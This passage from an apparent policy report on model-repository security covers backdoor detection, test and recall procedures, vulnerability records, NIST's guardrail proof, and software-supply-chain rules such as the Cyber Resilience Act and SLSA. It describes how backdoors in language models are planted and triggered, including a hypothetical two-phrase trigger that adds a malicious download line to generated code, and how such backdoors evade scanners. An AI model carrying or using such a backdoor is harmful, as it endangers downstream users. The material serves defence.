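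The theorem rules out a feasible test that catches every backdoor in every model. It does not show that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable, since the second result covers much simpler models. It is also consistent with the detection rates above, which concern ordinary backdoors.

It also allows defences that don't rely on detection. An operator can verify the training only if it also controls the random numbers, because repeating the university's fine-tuning with the university's own random seed could reproduce a backdoor hidden in that seed. A standard that requires repeated training should therefore have the operator choose the seed before training begins. Adding random noise to a classifier's inputs can also disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes those inputs. Training the model a little further is less dependable, because the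 signature-based backdoor can survive it.

An attacker who can only poison data has less power than a developer, who controls the weights and the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that if a model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too, by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. An operator has no labelled examples of the trigger before an attack, so the result will mostly help investigators afterwards. It also suggests that a dishonest developer is a greater concern than a stranger who posts poisoned web pages.

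### Tests for the university's model

Given this evidence, the standard tier's basic test could have five parts:

1. **Scan the base.** The operator runs a trigger scanner on the foreign developer's release once and reuses the result for every derivative.
2. **Scan the submission.** It runs the same scanner on the exact files that users will download, and again on any compressed copy.
3. **Compare the two.** It compares weights and outputs, and an analyst reads the highest-ranked words.
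4. **Test behaviour.** It gives both models 3,000 private prompts based on the declared use, in every language the supplier claims to support. The prompts vary details such as dates, names and system prompts.
5. **Test the tests.** For each base model, it plants a known backdoor in one copy and trains a harmless control on the same prompts. An analyst who doesn't know which is which runs the first four parts on both. The operator then deletes the backdoored copy.

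An alarm puts the model on hold while an analyst adds the suspected trigger to 100 new prompts. If the trigger reliably produces harmful behaviour, the operator rejects the model. If it doesn't, a second analyst must agree before the model moves on.

For the higher tier, an independent laboratory should also run the large word search for the most dangerous behaviours and try to build a backdoor that evades the operator's tests. If the laboratory succeeds easily, passing those tests is much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor.

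Suppose the scanner finds nothing in the base but flags the phrase "Assignment question:" in the university's model, because the phrase makes the model's answers unusually similar. The analyst finds that hundreds of the university's training questions start with the phrase, and their answers all begin by asking what the student has tried. The model answers new questions that start with the phrase in the same way, and gives no harmful advice. Two analysts clear the alarm, and the university adds the behaviour to its model card. The comparison turns up words such as "lecture" and "student", and the 3,000 prompts reveal nothing unexpected.

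### How to word a pass

The download page should not call the model "safe", "clean" or "free of backdoors". It could say this instead:

> The repository tested these files (manifest hash attached) on 1 December 2026 and found no harmful planted behaviour. It used the scanner version, comparisons and 3,000 prompts listed in the test report. In published trials on 8-billion-parameter models, this scanner found 10 of 12 backdoors triggered by one fixed phrase. It may miss backdoors triggered by a topic, a writing style or a combination of phrases. No test can rule out every backdoor, and nobody has verified how the developer trained the base model.

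The statement gives the scanner's record rather than a probability that the model is harmless, because nobody knows how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 contained a backdoor like those in the trials, a pass would reduce the chance that a model had one to about one in 6,000. A pass would not change the chance that it had a backdoor the tests can't detect.

The pass applies only to the test methods available on the date of the statement. The operator should sign the statement as an attestation and link it to the full test report, including the alarm that the analysts cleared. A hospital can then see that the model was tested as a teaching assistant and that nobody has tested it on patients' questions.

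## Handling flaws found after distribution

A model that passed every test in December may turn out in March to have a backdoor that the scanner missed. By then people have downloaded it, built products on it and perhaps fine-tuned it. The operator has five jobs:

1. **Block.** It stops new downloads once an analyst reproduces the flaw or finds the report believable. The operator can easily lift this hold if the report proves wrong, so one person should be able to order it at any hour.
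2. **Identify.** It searches its bills of materials for every derivative and compressed copy, and its download records for the accounts that took them.
3. **Warn.** It tells those users which files have the flaw and what to do in the meantime.
4. **Replace.** It offers a corrected version or an alternative, after the usual admission checks.
5. **Record.** It publishes a signed decision with the evidence, dates and file hashes.

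A flawed model's page should stay online with a warning in place of the download button. If the operator deletes the page, someone who finds an old copy of the model on a server next year will have nowhere to look it up.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

How much the operator can do depends on whose machines run the model.

| Task | Gateway run by the operator | Weights already downloaded |
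|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Switch it off for everyone | Ask each user to stop |
| Reduce the harm | Filter requests and answers | Offer a filter for users to install |
| Replace the model | Swap it behind the same address | Publish a new version for users to install |
| Find past harm | Search stored requests, if there are any | Ask users to search their own |
| Find copies | Check its own servers | Contact the first recipients, who may have passed it on |

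Some developers already limit access to a model before releasing its weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, while the company strengthened its safeguards. An operator with both a gateway and a repository could similarly offer higher-tier models on the gateway for a trial period before releasing their weights.

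The closest thing to an off switch for downloaded weights is a revocation list, a signed list of the manifest hashes of withdrawn models. The user's software checks the list before loading a model and refuses to load anything on it. This works only for people who run software that checks the list and keep it connected. An edited copy has a different hash, so the list misses it unless somebody finds the copy and adds its hash.

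The list is itself a target, because a forged entry could shut down a model that a hospital relies on. Two people should therefore sign each new edition. Each edition should also expire after a few days, so that software can detect when an attacker is blocking newer ones.

### What happened to models with public warnings

Public warnings alone don't get flawed models out of use. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that had security flags as of January 2026. The flags came from Insights DB, a database of automated scans by the security company Protect AI. They cover files that can run code during loading, hidden changes to a model's structure, and unsafe operations that run when the model does, but not poisoned training data.

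| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, a code-sharing site | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Derivative models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These figures need care because a flag doesn't prove an attack. The model with the most references is a Hugging Face test file, and the list includes YOLO11, a widely used vision model. Earlier research found that many such flags are false alarms. A model's name in a program's code also doesn't prove that anyone ran it. However, the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run.

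Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how programs load the models and found 553 places where the code could trigger the flaw in the flag. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard against unsafe files, and in another 261, the developer had left the safeguard out or turned it off. None of the recurring patterns included a hash or signature check.

The study found that thousands of references remained while the warnings were public, but it counted them at one point in time, so it can't show how many developers dropped a model after a warning. One likely reason so many remained is that the warning is on the model's web page, which a program never loads when it downloads a model by name. Developers of ordinary software get alerts from tools that compare their components with lists of known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues want the download function to give the same kind of warning for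 models. An operator that supplies its own download tool could add one without waiting for anybody else.

Derivatives make warnings harder to follow. One flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned versions. Four of those versions had moved to safetensors. The other 20 kept the old file format, and nobody had scanned most of them.

### Why software vulnerability records fit models badly

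The standard record of a software flaw is a CVE, an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. A typical entry might state that versions of a program before 2.4 have a flaw that version 2.4 fixes. A company compares the entry with the version it runs and installs the update if it is affected.

A flaw in a model may be a tendency to behave in a certain way, so a vulnerability database entry may have no faulty line of code to describe. For example, a backdoor might work in 60% of attempts, and that rate can change with the system prompt or after compression.

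A model's version number doesn't carry over to its derivatives, which have their own names and numbering. Even with a complete record of which models were derived from which, the operator can identify only those that might have the flaw, since fine-tuning can preserve, weaken or remove it.

Flaws found in AI models after distribution often have no patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, describes how this complicates coordinated disclosure, the practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. If no fix is coming, it is unclear when the secrecy should end. The report identified only one CVE entry, as of September 2022, for a flaw in a machine learning model. It concerned a spam filter that attackers could copy and then learn to evade.

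NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE entries for models should stay rare. Almost any model can be jailbroken or made to reveal training data, so an entry for each model would repeat the same warning without helping anyone fix the flaw. NVIDIA would assign most CVEs to the software that loads a model or controls access to it. The CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view from its AI working group, which was drafting guidance on when AI flaws should get an entry.

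NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models, because the weights are a specific file that people can track. A repository most needs a record in this case. NVIDIA is probably right that thousands of jailbreak entries would bury the useful ones. But it would rather leave many poisoned models to supply-chain controls, which can stop a bad file only if somebody publishes its hash.

### Attempts at records for models

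Two formats for ordinary software build on the SBOM. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) explains that VEX records whether a known flaw matters in a particular setting, while CSAF gives security advisories a standard structure. A hospital's software could use both to identify which of the hospital's systems need attention.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) adapts VEX to AI systems with four statuses: not affected, affected but mitigated, affected and in need of review, and under investigation. Its software chooses a status partly by checking whether the faulty code runs. This works for a bug in a library, but a backdoor in a model has no separate code to monitor, so an operator would have to set the status by testing the model.

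Flaws are also poorly linked to a model's descendants. *TAIBOM* (2025) notes that SPDX and CycloneDX can attach a CVE to a component but don't connect it to training or to models that depend on that component. The lineage fields in a bill of materials would let an operator's software trace these connections. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) ties each advisory to the hashes of the model and its software container, so that the advisory applies to an exact set of files.

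Maintainers of AI flaw databases have trouble deciding what to list. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a non-profit project, all from 2022 and 2023. AVID has since added 277 reports, but Majumdar writes in *What's New in AVID* that the project won't label any new reports "vulnerabilities" until the field agrees on a definition. China opened a government-backed database of flaws in AI products in December 2025, according to Webull.

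FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, avoids the dispute by accepting every kind of flaw. Its developers' paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 existing reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person reporting the flaw accessed it, which developers also need. FLARE-AI has six required fields and can send one machine-readable report to several developers and databases at once. This gets the report to the right people, but somebody still has to test the derivatives.

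A repository can start recording flaws before a common format exists. A useful record would include the manifest hash, the base model, the harmful behaviour, the conditions that trigger it, how often the behaviour occurred in tests, and the status of each known derivative.

### NIST's proof and one-time certificates

In June 2026 NIST publicised a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, as a reason to abandon "one and done" security for AI. The proof is about guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system should refuse.

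Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with a policy that forbids certain prompts. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many forbidden ones, because adding a harmless sentence to one produces another. A checker *C* receives a statement *T* and a possible proof *p*, and returns 1 only if *p* proves *T*. The theorem states that for every checker there is a true statement *T* about the forbidden prompts such that

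*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*.

The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth:

1. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt.
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
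3. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then try every prompt and every proof until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt.
4. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. For large *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction.

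The statement that the checker can't confirm is about how short a program can produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompt will evade any policy. A filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would let nothing harmful through.

Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this situation, but in one of its two cases the checker fails to confirm the statement because the statement is false. The stronger argument is practical: a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can test them all. Vassilev also cites experiments in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded.

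NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have. A gateway operator can do all of this, but a repository can't update the guardrails on other people's computers.

How long a one-time certificate stays valid depends on what it certifies. If the university's files matched their signed hashes in December, the same files will still match in ten years. A certificate that the model resists harmful prompts covers only the attacks people had tried when it was issued. The proof doesn't deal with backdoors, but certificates for backdoor tests also go out of date, because researchers keep finding new ways to hide and detect backdoors. A standard should put an expiry date on behavioural results but not on integrity results.

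### Recalling the university's model

Suppose that in March 2027 a security laboratory reports a backdoor in the foreign developer's base model. If one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message, any program the model writes will include an added line that downloads code from an outside server. The operator's scanner tested only one phrase at a time, so it missed the combination.

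An analyst reproduces the behaviour within three hours, and the operator suspends downloads of everything derived from that base. A search of the bills of materials finds the university's model, a 4-bit copy that the operator made, and a model that a law school fine-tuned. The analyst tests each one with both phrases present.

| Model | Answers with the harmful line | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign base model | 97 of 100 | Add to the revocation list, although the repository never distributed it |
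| University's model | 61 of 100 | Revoke |
| 4-bit copy | 58 of 100 | Revoke |
| Law school's model | 0 of 3,000 | Keep suspended and investigate |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in the university's model without removing it. The law school's result means the true rate is probably below 0.1%, but a slightly different phrase might still work. The operator tries several hundred variations of the phrase before it restores the model, and it adds a note about the base model to the download page.

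If the operator also runs the university's model on a gateway, it switches the model off the same afternoon. It then searches the stored requests for the two phrases and warns anyone who received a program containing the harmful line.

Downloaded copies take much longer to deal with. According to the operator's records, 212 accounts downloaded the model a total of 640 times, and the operator writes to all of them that day. Within two weeks, 180 confirm that they have stopped using the model, but the other 32 never reply. One of the 180 is a company that built the model into a homework app for 40 schools. The schools don't appear in the operator's records, so the company has to warn them itself.

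The operator also has to decide whether to publish the trigger. Users need it to search their logs, but attackers could use it against copies that are still running. The operator gives it to the 212 registered downloaders at once and publishes it after 14 days. A longer delay would do little good, since that many recipients are unlikely to keep it secret and no patch is coming.

The university can't repair the model with confidence, because further training might only hide the backdoor better. But it kept its training transcript and its 60,000 questions, so it can repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model in about two hours of computing time. The result goes through every admission check as version 2.0. The page for version 1.0 stays up, with the signed decision and a link to the replacement.

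### Minimum clauses

Many suppliers aren't ready to receive a report like the laboratory's. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting security flaws, but only 18% explicitly mentioned flaws in AI. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 systems they compared allowed anonymous reporting. Anonymity matters for a student or employee who suspects a flaw in their own institution's model.

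Drafters can borrow deadlines from existing rules. China gives suppliers of network products two days to report a flaw to a national database, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The American bill on military AI would allow 72 hours for poisoned data and seven days for a new backdoor, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets deadlines for software. Seven days is too long for a public repository, where people keep downloading the model while the supplier investigates.

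The support period is harder to set, because a university group may dissolve when its grant ends. But in a recall, the supplier mostly answers questions and helps with tests, which is a much smaller commitment than promising a patch. EN 304 223 also calls for the secure disposal or transfer of models at the end of their life, according to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*. Transfer is more useful in a repository, since deleting the operator's copy doesn't remove the others.

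The clauses could read as follows:

1. **Contact point.** The supplier and the operator each publish an address for reports of flaws. They accept anonymous reports and acknowledge every report within two working days. The form asks for the manifest hash, the behaviour and the steps to reproduce it.
2. **Reporting deadline.** The supplier tells the operator about a suspected backdoor, altered file or compromised training system within 72 hours of learning of it, even if it has not confirmed the problem. The operator decides within 24 hours of any report whether to suspend downloads. It warns everyone who downloaded the model within 24 hours of confirming a serious flaw.
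3. **Revocation list.** The operator publishes a signed list of withdrawn manifest hashes, with the reason, date and any replacement for each. It issues a new edition every day, and each edition expires after seven days. The operator's download tool and loading software refuse a listed model unless the user records a reason for overriding the refusal. The supplier can appeal, but the entry stays in place until the operator decides.
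4. **Support period.** At admission, the supplier names a date until which it will answer reports and help test the model, at least two years away. It also names a successor or gives the operator permission to maintain the model afterwards. If nobody takes over, the operator labels the model "unsupported" and removes it from the higher tier. The operator keeps download records and sends warnings for as long as it offers the model and for five years after that.
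5. **Retesting.** The operator repeats the behavioural tests once a year. It also repeats them when somebody reports a flaw in the base model or a close relative, when a new method finds backdoors that the old tests missed, when the supplier declares a new use, and when the model passes 500 downloads. A change to any file sends the model back through the full admission process.

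## How the rules compare with those for software

Signatures, bills of materials and reporting deadlines all come from ordinary software, and governments have been writing rules about them since 2021. The United States relied on its power as a customer and has since made most of its requirements optional. The European Union passed a law backed by fines, though most of it doesn't apply until December 2027.

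### The American self-attestation form

The American rules grew out of the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers got into federal agencies through a compromised software supplier. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes what followed. NIST wrote the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of good practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, told agencies to get statements from suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed these practices. CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote a common form for these statements.

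According to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, OMB's first memorandum, M-22-18 of September 2022, covered firmware, operating systems, applications, cloud services and products containing software, and its second, M-23-16, clarified that the producer of the finished product had to sign the form. If an agency had bought a homework app containing the university's model, the app's maker would have had to sign, but not the university or the foreign developer.

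CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* reports that agencies couldn't buy software from suppliers that couldn't attest, although OMB could give an agency more time to collect the attestation form for a product.

The form required only a supplier's own signature as proof. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important Secure-by-Design concepts*, an opinion piece by an employee of the security company Black Duck, defends the form but concedes that suppliers can game statements they sign themselves. Biden later ordered suppliers to back their statements with technical evidence in a machine-readable format. President Trump cancelled that plan in 2025 but kept the existing form, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*. His administration also dropped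 a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*.

### Why the form became optional

On 23 January 2026 OMB's director withdrew both memoranda and replaced them with a much shorter one, M-26-05. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, gave three reasons: the old rules imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

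Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may continue to use the form and may require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, that SBOM should describe the system customers actually use.

Software companies had complained about the form for years. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable said that some agencies asked questions beyond those on the form and that some wanted statements about products long out of support. Nicholas Leiserson, a White House cyber official under Biden, replied that the form takes roughly three hours to complete. CyberScoop gives the government's estimate as three hours and 20 minutes.

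Both descriptions could be accurate. A company that needed separate forms for 100 products would spend 333 hours on them, or about two months of one person's time. James Lewis, another former official, argued that the real burden was suppliers' fear of liability for false statements. If he is right, the form was partly working as intended, because that fear gives suppliers a reason to check that their statements are true.

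The critics also expect the repeal to create more paperwork. Allan Friedman, the former CISA official whose proposals for AI bills of materials are discussed earlier, said the common form helped agencies that couldn't design their own checks and saved suppliers from dozens of different requirements. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* confirms that contractors must now follow each agency's rules separately. The Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the repeal but urged the White House to guard against fragmented requirements.

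A national repository can largely avoid fragmentation, because one operator sets the conditions for everyone who downloads from it. It also doesn't have to rely on suppliers' signed statements as much as a federal agency buying a closed program does, since the operator has the model files and can check many of the claims itself.

### The 2026 elements for software bills of materials

In July 2026 CISA and 17 partner organisations, 15 of them from other countries, replaced the American government's 2021 list of what an SBOM should contain. The old list had seven data fields and the new one has 17. These are the ten additions:

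- **About the bill:** the author's signature, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the tool that produced it, the version of the bill itself, and the "generation context", which is the stage of development at which the author wrote it.
- **About each component:** a hash, the algorithm that produced the hash, and the licence.

The generation context would be useful for models too, because it would show whether the training system produced the bill of materials during the run or someone reconstructed it later.

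The 2021 version covered only a product's top-level components, while the new list also covers the components inside them. Authors must also distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. However, the elements "do not create new requirements", so they are binding only if a contract or law makes them so.

CISA applies the elements to AI software but leaves any additional AI-specific fields to other documents, such as the G7 list. On their own, the elements have two serious gaps for models.

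The hash field covers an "executable component artifact", and a bill of materials may leave out files that aren't code. A safetensors file contains only numbers, so the university could follow the list and still omit all 16 GB of its weights.

The list also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. The university's fine-tuned model runs without the base model, so the base model is an ancestor rather than a dependency. If someone later found a backdoor in the base model, a hospital could search its SBOMs, find no mention of that model and wrongly conclude that its systems were unaffected.

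CISA advises developers who copy code from another project to record it as a modified copy of the original and to list that copy as a dependency. A standard for models could treat fine-tuning the same way, so that every fine-tuned model's bill of materials would list its base model.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and connected devices supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if they are free. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes the product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name.

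- **Component list.** The manufacturer prepares a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Authorities can ask to see it, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it.
- **Security at release.** The product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities, uses secure default settings and protects its data and programs from unauthorised changes.
- **Support period.** The manufacturer handles vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Each security update stays available for at least ten years.
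- **Reporting.** The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.
- **Conformity assessment.** The manufacturer assesses the risks, documents how the product meets the requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Stricter procedures apply to "important" products such as browsers and password managers. "Critical" products such as smartcards may eventually need a certificate.

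Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products even if they were not at fault, which can include damage caused by a failure to provide security updates.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's rules for the bodies that assess products took effect on 11 June 2026, and its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. In July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance of more than 80 pages, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Companies normally show that they comply by following an approved European standard. But by July the EU had not approved one for any type of product, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July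 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

That independent guide also reports that the new reporting website doesn't yet record when a manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw, which is when the 24-hour limit starts. A model repository should record this time in its own report form, or nobody will be able to tell whether a supplier met its deadline.

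Two of the law's requirements would be too weak for models. In the homework app's SBOM, the university's model could be a top-level dependency, so the list could stop there and leave out the foreign base model. The 24-hour reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited the flaw. Such evidence might never appear for a backdoor, because the attacker's trigger can look like an ordinary phrase and many users keep no logs. The reporting deadline proposed earlier therefore also covers suspected backdoors.

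### Whether a model file is a product

The European Union law's definitions don't mention model weights. They define software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". Weights are numbers that code reads, so on a literal reading a file of weights by itself is not software. It is not a component either, because the law defines a component as software or hardware.

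There is also a reasonable argument that the law covers weights. They determine what a program does, much as code does, and a court might care more about that than about the file's format. Most releases also include some code, such as the university's chat template or other suppliers' loading scripts. It would be odd for the law to cover the university's template but not the 16 GB of weights released with it.

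If weights count as software, whether they are a product also depends on how they are delivered. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, software that users obtain and run on their own systems is a product, while software they only access remotely is not. The same model could therefore be a product when a user downloads it from a repository but not when the user queries it through a gateway.

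CMS takes a more practical approach, treating a business that puts an open model into a product and sells it under its own name as the manufacturer. It also considers fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of a substantial modification, which can make somebody the manufacturer of an existing product. The second point is convincing for a chatbot that was already on sale, but less so for a bare set of weights, because the law defines a substantial modification as a change to a product already on the market, and the weights may never have been a product.

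A national standard should avoid the problem by stating what it covers, for example "every file in a model release, whether or not it contains code".

### Free models and public repositories

Even if a model file is a product, the law covers it only when somebody supplies it commercially. The European Union treats supply as commercial if the maker charges for the software or uses it to earn money from other services. The university gives its model away and earns nothing from it, so its model is probably exempt. The foreign developer's model may not be, because a developer might release free weights to attract customers to its paid hosting.

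The law also sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support particular open-source projects over the long term. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. It is not allowed to use the CE mark. The category covers only free and open-source software, whose source code is public and whose licence lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. An open-weight model whose licence bans commercial use would not qualify.

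Hosting products on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying them to the market, so a public body that only stores and distributes models is probably exempt. Its position is less clear if it takes over maintenance of a model after the supplier leaves, since it might then be acting as a steward.

The company behind the homework app is clearly covered if it sells the app. It must take care that outside components, including free ones that were never on the market, don't make its product insecure. The checks suggested in the law are looking for a CE mark, a history of security updates and entries in vulnerability databases, or running additional tests. For the university's model, the first three would probably find nothing useful, so the company would have to rely on testing. If a repository published its test results and bills of materials, every company using its models would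 have much less of this checking to do.

EU member states may not add their own cybersecurity requirements for selling products that already comply with the law, but any public or private body may set stricter conditions for what it buys or uses. An admission standard is therefore easier to defend as a condition of using the state's own repository than as a national rule for every model on sale.

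### SLSA's build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known voluntary scheme for showing how software was built. Google proposed it in 2021, and OpenSSF now maintains it. Version 1.0, from 2023, sets out four build levels. Training is the closest thing a model has to a build, so the university could aim for similar levels for training.

| Level | What the software supplier provides | What it protects against | Equivalent for the university |
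|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No build record | Nothing | Weights without a training record |
| 1 | A record of how it built the software | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version | Its own training log |
| 2 | A record signed by the hosted platform that ran the build | Tampering after the build | A log signed by a national research cloud |
| 3 | A signed record from a platform that isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of its reach | Tampering during the build by other users, and forged records | A signed log from an isolated job that can't reach the cloud's key |

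The university's training log would put it at about level 1. Moving the two-hour fine-tuning run to a suitable public cloud could raise it to level 2 or 3 with little extra work for the researchers.

A high level provides little evidence that the inputs are safe. If a developer puts malicious code into a program, a level 3 platform will still build it as written and sign an accurate record, just as a training platform would with poisoned data.

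### Requirements side by side

| | US federal purchasing since January 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | SLSA | Possible rule for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component list | SBOM if an agency asks for one | SBOM of at least the top-level dependencies | Build inputs, though the list may be incomplete | Software, base models and datasets |
| Integrity | Each agency decides | Protection from unauthorised changes, and secure updates | Hash of the result, in a signed record from level 2 | One signed manifest of all files |
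| Build evidence | Optional self-attestation | Risk assessment and technical documentation | Record of where and how the build ran | Training transcript and ancestry test |
| Vulnerability handling | Each agency decides | Fixes for about five years, and a warning within 24 hours of learning of exploitation | None | Reports of suspected flaws within 72 hours, a revocation list and repeat tests |
| Liability | Contract terms and claims over false statements | Fines, plus product liability under a separate directive | None | Supplier answers for its statements, and product maker for harm |

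Liability is the hardest of these to adapt. The university had no practical way to find a backdoor that was triggered only when two phrases appeared together. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would have a good reason to stop publishing models. But if nobody were liable, the schools and hospitals that used the model would bear the losses.

A fairer rule would make the supplier responsible for false statements and for failing to report what it knew. A company that sells a product containing the model would be responsible for harm to its customers, because it chose the model, earns money from it and can test it for the product's particular use.

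### What carries over to models

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and the rules for software apply directly to that part. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that developers use to prepare data, train models and run them. The projects listed 4,664 direct dependencies and drew on 11,508 packages in all, with about 392 million lines of code. Their dependencies contained nearly four times as much code as the projects themselves.

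In early 2026, attackers compromised a dependency in the system that builds LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models. The resulting release stole cloud passwords and other secrets. Such attacks are another reason to include an ordinary SBOM in a model's bill of materials.

Hashes and signatures also carry over unchanged, because they work on any file. So do contact addresses for reporting flaws and the basic idea of a build record.

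Some steps in making a model are as repeatable as ordinary software builds. Cesarano and Monperrus propose splitting the work into parts and using exact checks wherever the same input should give the same output, as in cleaning data, changing the file format or compressing weights. Only training would need a different kind of evidence. Liu and Tsai recreated compressed files exactly, which supports this approach.

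### Training that nobody can repeat exactly

The strongest check on a software build is for independent developers to repeat it, using the same source code and following the same steps. If their file has the same hash as the original, an intruder on the original build machine can't have added anything. If the hashes differ, somebody should investigate.

This reasoning fails for training, because rounding differences give even two untampered runs different hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a training cluster and plants a backdoor, while the cluster still signs a valid record of the run. Repeating the run on clean machines would not expose the backdoor, because the resulting file would differ even if the original run had been untampered. They conclude that SLSA and in-toto only "relocate" the problem, because users have to trust whoever signed the record.

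Their claim that no independent party can verify a model is too strong. The training check described earlier allowed for normal rounding differences and still detected every test manipulation in a 4-billion-parameter model. Cesarano and Monperrus also consider such methods promising, though not yet ready for the largest training runs. A standard can therefore still rely on repeating the build if it accepts results within a measured tolerance instead of requiring identical ones. This works for the university's fine-tuning but is much less practical for the foreign developer's base model.

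### Models with several parents

A developer can merge three models into one or train a new model on the answers of another. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing build records can't represent this because they assume each result has a single parent.

That overstates the contrast with software. Their own 48 projects use thousands of packages, and a SLSA record can list many inputs, so the university could name three merged models in one record.

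The more important difference is that the parts of a merged model can't simply be separated again. A program usually keeps a library as a distinct piece, so a developer can replace a faulty version and rebuild. Merging blends the parent models into one set of numbers. If one of three parents has a backdoor, the supplier has to go back to the original models and merge the other two again.

Build records also tend to cover only one organisation's work. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible, but no system recorded all the models derived from it. The strongest practical argument for requiring dataset names and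 hashes in a bill of materials is that users need to find the models derived from a bad dataset, as well as the datasets behind a bad model.

### Behaviour that nobody can read from the file

Reviewers can compare two versions of a program and read the lines that changed. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish program files from trained ones, whose behaviour people can't work out by inspecting them. Comparing the weights of two models gives clues, as the backdoor tests showed, but doesn't explain what the new model will do.

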